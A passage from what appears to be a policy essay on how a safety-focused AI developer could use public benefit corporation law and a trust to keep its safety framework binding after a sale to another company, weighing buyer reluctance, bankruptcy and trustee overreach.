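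Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to choose a buyer. In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on a deal involving MPower Financing, a student-loan company that is a public benefit corporation. The deal let MPower's lenders cut the other shareholders' stake from 74.5% to 15% and appoint most of the board. The court held that the directors had no duty to maximise the price (Sidley, *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, 2026). OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors could favour a buyer that accepted safety terms over one that paid more.

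A company with a protected mission can still attract buyers. Unilever offered its promises to win the auction for Ben & Jerry's, and paid about 24 times the company's operating income for the year before. But when Unilever was later preparing to part with its ice-cream business, Fortune (2024) noted that the public dispute might make some potential buyers uneasy and that it was unclear how the arrangement would carry over to a new owner. One ice-cream company with a famous brand is also weak evidence about frontier AI developers.

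A harder problem is that a demanding clause may drive away careful buyers, who will estimate the cost of complying and withdraw. If Larch then runs out of money, a careless company can buy the weights in bankruptcy with no agreement attached. Larch could let the Trust waive terms for a buyer in an emergency, but every buyer would then claim an emergency to avoid the terms.

Corvin's own policy may also be better than Larch's. If Corvin has 200 security engineers and Larch has 15, forcing Corvin to keep Larch's procedures could weaken protection, and having two sets of rules in one company makes mistakes more likely. Under the third term, Corvin could show the assessor that its own framework protects the public at least as well. It would have to reveal confidential security details, and the assessor might judge wrongly. But that burden should be modest for a buyer with a stronger policy, and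 a buyer with a weaker one would have to explain the difference before it could drop the old safeguards.

Finally, the Trust could misuse its power. An owner cannot vote out self-appointing trustees, who might stretch a safety agreement to cover Corvin's military contracts, for example. Larch can limit that risk by confining the Trust's power to the attached framework and letting the duty on new models expire after five years. If Corvin is a large frontier developer by then, SB 53 will still require it to follow whatever framework it publishes.
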